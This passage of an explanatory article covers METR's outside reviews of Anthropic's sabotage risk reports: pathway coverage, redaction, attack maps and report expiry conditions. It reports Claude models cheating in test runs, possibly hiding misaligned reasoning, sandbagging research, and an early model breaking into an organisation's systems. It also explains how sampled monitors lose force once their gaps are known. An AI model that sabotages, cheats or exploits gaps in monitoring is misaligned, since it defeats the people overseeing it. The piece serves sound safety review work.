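Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team has reviewed the company's risk reports, as has METR, which Bowman describes as having no financial relationship with Anthropic. Both accepted the conclusion of the first report, on Claude Opus 4, but disputed parts of the reasoning. Anthropic's August 2026 report also has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A Claude model may well spot mistakes in the argument, but its approval can't count for much when the question is whether to trust it.

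### October 2025: agreement on all nine pathways

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) split Anthropic's case into separate claims and rated each one. One claim, a form of the coverage claim, was that low risk on each of the nine pathways would mean low sabotage risk overall. METR agreed with this claim and rated both the reasoning and the information behind it as sufficient. It also agreed that each pathway contributed little risk.

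METR's review is modest evidence that the list of nine pathways was complete. METR did not object to the claim, but it also did not describe any search for a tenth pathway. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, by contrast, drew up their own pathways.

METR did find a gap within two pathways. Anthropic's assessment of research sabotage focused on how well a model runs experiments and writes code. METR pointed out that a model could also do damage by steering a team towards the wrong research. Anthropic's February 2026 report listed "proposing and exploring unpromising paths" as a form of sandbagging, but Anthropic still estimated the damage as the extra time needed for a specific experiment or safeguard. That estimate would not include the damage done when a team completes the wrong experiment on schedule.

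METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging research or poisoning training data. The difficulty depends on Anthropic's precautions, and METR thought existing models could do either without any.

The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its intentions during complex tasks. METR thought simple forms of misaligned reasoning might be "instinctual", so the model wouldn't need to write them down. Training could even have taught it not to. Hidden reasoning would weaken the tests of the model's aims and also the monitoring, which Anthropic relied on for most pathways. METR considered it unlikely in such a limited model, and the possibility only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

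By then, Anthropic had already revised parts of the report in response to METR's questions. It had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9.

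### March 2026: doubts about three pathways

METR reviewed two successive versions of the report on Opus 4.6 and published both reviews on 12 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted the coverage claim, now for eight pathways, and agreed that the overall risk was very low. But it only "mostly" agreed about diffuse sandbagging, poisoned training data and sabotage of government decisions.

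For those three pathways, Anthropic had rated the model's lack of propensity as a strong reason for confidence. METR doubted that the tests of the model's aims were sensitive enough to support that rating, because the model might recognise the test scenarios as artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Its own measurements found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, although the procedures for the two were not identical.

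The evidence about the model's limits was also thin. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally thought this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

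METR raised three points about routes that Anthropic had missed or underrated:

- Misalignment could spread among copies of the model used outside Anthropic and then reach the copies inside.
- A model probably has many more places to look for extra access than any single employee does.
- The argument about sabotage at other AI developers would be much weaker if one of them began using Claude on a large scale, so the report should list this as a condition that would undermine it.

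After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped its first two objections. METR's updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) kept the third, that the report lacked a condition to guard against its list going out of date. The 2025 report had included such a condition, but Anthropic removed it.

METR also wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew that an early version of the model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test in January. This does not contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but it shows how much a record of no known incidents depends on how thoroughly people look for them. In 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents.

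The way the January incident was found is a point in favour of outside review. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the group that contained the incident. Staff came across that group while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

### October 2026: a lighter review

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review of the misalignment section in the August report "relatively lightweight". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Reviewers who have only a report can test whether its argument is coherent, but not whether it describes the company's systems accurately, so their agreement is weak evidence that the company hasn't missed any routes.

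METR has also disagreed with Anthropic outright, though on a different subject, AI automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the risk was low but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

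### What a reviewer can check

METR's access has varied a good deal, and so has Anthropic's control over what METR could publish. The last row of the table refers to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which shows how redaction can affect a review, though the assessment did not concern pathways.

| Review | What METR had | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
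|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: Opus 4 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to a checklist and further questions, one staff interview | Check the text before publication | No changes |
| March 2026: Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| October 2026: misalignment | Internal version of the report | Redact or veto | No redactions |
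| November 2026: speed of AI research | Extensive private data | Redact, but METR could disclose this | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Reviewers can settle some questions that a report leaves open by asking the developer privately. METR learned that Anthropic's automated check of training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had looked over the ones it missed. Anthropic also told METR that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

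A reviewer who depends on the company's answers can only learn what the company knows. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It wanted to compare the company's checklist answers with what individual employees believed, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies. An employee can expose a false answer, but someone has to inspect the systems to find a permission that everyone has forgotten about.

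Since October 2026, METR has been better placed to check such a list. Six of its staff have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

A veto makes favourable reviews less informative, because readers can't tell whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one. Anthropic reduced this problem for Opus 4.6 by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

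When a company redacts a report, METR considers how much it removed, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether it weighed them fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements. The public report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and done little to improve the public's understanding of the risk. The report still showed all the pathways and their ratings.

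In the November assessment, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers could not see most of the evidence for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR about the evidence it could not discuss.

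### Why a detailed map stays private

Outsiders need detail to check a list of attack routes, but the same detail would help an attacker. A full attack graph would record which systems the monitoring covers, which accounts can reach which computers, and what each permission leads to. A reviewer could use the graph to look for missing paths, but a thief could also search it for an open one. A vaguer statement, such as "Monitoring is a moderate reason for confidence", would tell an attacker almost nothing, but reviewers would have almost nothing to test.

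Some safeguards are safer to describe publicly than others. A physical limit on how much data can leave a building each day still works if everyone knows about it, but a monitor that samples only some activity works less well once an attacker knows which activity it ignores. A developer could therefore publish more about safeguards like the data limit, though outside checking may matter most for safeguards like the monitor.

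AI developers have another reason to be cautious about publishing a map, because it could end up in the training data of later models. METR suggested that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming strategies from its training data, or training models to forget them. A model would then have to work out for itself how to commit sabotage without getting caught, instead of building on existing ideas.

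METR's reviews discuss weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards, and they end with a canary string, a unique series of characters that developers can search for to exclude documents from training data. This works only if developers search for it, and a summary or translation may not include the string. It also doesn't stop a model from reading the document while browsing the internet. Keeping the map private doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a model deployed internally may be able to read the company's files.

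So far, the compromise has been to publish the broad pathways with their ratings and show more detail to a few reviewers. The public can therefore judge the broad pathways but not the specific attack paths within them, where omissions are more likely.

### When a report stops applying

A list can be sound when a developer publishes it and wrong a few months later. For some of the 13 claims on which its February 2026 report relied, Anthropic gave a numerical threshold beyond which the claim would be in doubt:

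| Claim | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning as its predecessor, or gains in its initial training equal to using five times the computing power |
| Many forms of monitoring give visibility into the model's behaviour | Fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of a new model's behaviour in a setting where a pathway clearly applies |
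| The model can't get past the existing safeguards | A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention |
| Capability tests would detect a dangerous ability to deceive | A new method cuts the failure rate on any of the sabotage tests to less than half that of Opus 4.6 |

Crossing one of these lines would mean that, until someone investigated, the report no longer gave good reason to think the model was safe, though it would not show that the model was dangerous. The numbers make it harder to explain away a change after it has happened, but most are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic publishes some test scores, but only its staff would know how many employees can see what a model is doing.

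The conditions also depend on the list. One is that a model that has already passed through Anthropic's tests attempts an unexpected and "egregiously misaligned action", but only if this could substantially raise the risk from a listed pathway. An equally bad action by an unlisted route would not meet that condition, although it would be better evidence that the list was incomplete.

### New routes under an old heading

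A change inside the company can open a route to harm that isn't on the list. Suppose an agent has 20 permissions, and a security team has checked all 190 pairs for dangerous combinations. If someone gives the agent one more permission, there are 20 new pairs that nobody has checked, along with many new combinations of three or more.

A new tool has a similar effect because it lets the model take new actions. A model that can only suggest changes to a document needs a person to make them, but the same model with an editing tool can make them itself. If the document is a training dataset, the heading "poisoning the training data" still applies after the tool is added, but the reason for considering that pathway unlikely might no longer hold.

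Greater ability can have the same result even when permissions and tools stay the same. Suppose an attack path has three steps, and a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, it completes the path once in a thousand attempts:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If a more capable model succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the path in 12.5% of attempts. An analyst who had reasonably dismissed this path as too difficult would now have to include it, even though nothing on the company's computers had changed.

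According to Bowman, Anthropic's staff found an issue with file permissions while working on the first report. Nobody had been tracking it, but it mattered for two or three of the nine pathways. Someone who later changes such a setting may not know that a safety argument relies on it.

### Keeping the assessment up to date

In its June 2026 progress report, METR argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising for misalignment than assessing a single model at its public release. A company-wide assessment can include models that customers never see, and repeating it can help reviewers notice new permissions and tools. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Its August report covered February to July, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and such reports appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic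 details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). An attack path that opened the day after one report could go unassessed for six months unless something prompted an earlier review.

The first report took even longer. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and the report on it followed in late October. Bowman said the team had spent most of the last several months gathering information. For each kind of strange behaviour, the team had to find out who would see it, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. It spent most of the remaining time arguing about threats, refining the list until it felt reasonably confident that ruling out those nine pathways would rule out sabotage more broadly.

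The team had originally planned to show separately that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it was not inclined to, and that Anthropic would stop it if it tried. Bowman said none of the three arguments quite worked. Without monitoring, the model could already do "quite scary things". Its aims seemed good, but the team couldn't rule out rare lapses, and no leading developer had all the monitoring it would need. The team therefore made a few dozen smaller claims and combined them differently for each pathway, which is why the list became so important.

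Anthropic had spent more than two years on safety cases before this, some of them for hypothetical future models. Bowman found that working with a real model dramatically changed the team's focus, because the team had to establish which safeguards were in place. The exercise also produced a list of improvements. He thought later reports should be quicker and advised other developers to start early. Outside review had been hard to arrange, and it took several attempts to settle what METR should ask for and which files it should see.

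Anthropic wrote in its February report that it had committed to producing such a report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult judgements about whether a model had crossed a threshold. The commitment, as quoted there, doesn't specify any pathways that a report must include, and Anthropic has since dropped and restored entries.

Critics doubt how much the policy binds Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI policy, objected that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is right, a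 reviewer who found a serious missing pathway could publish the finding, but neither document would oblige Anthropic to stop using the model internally.
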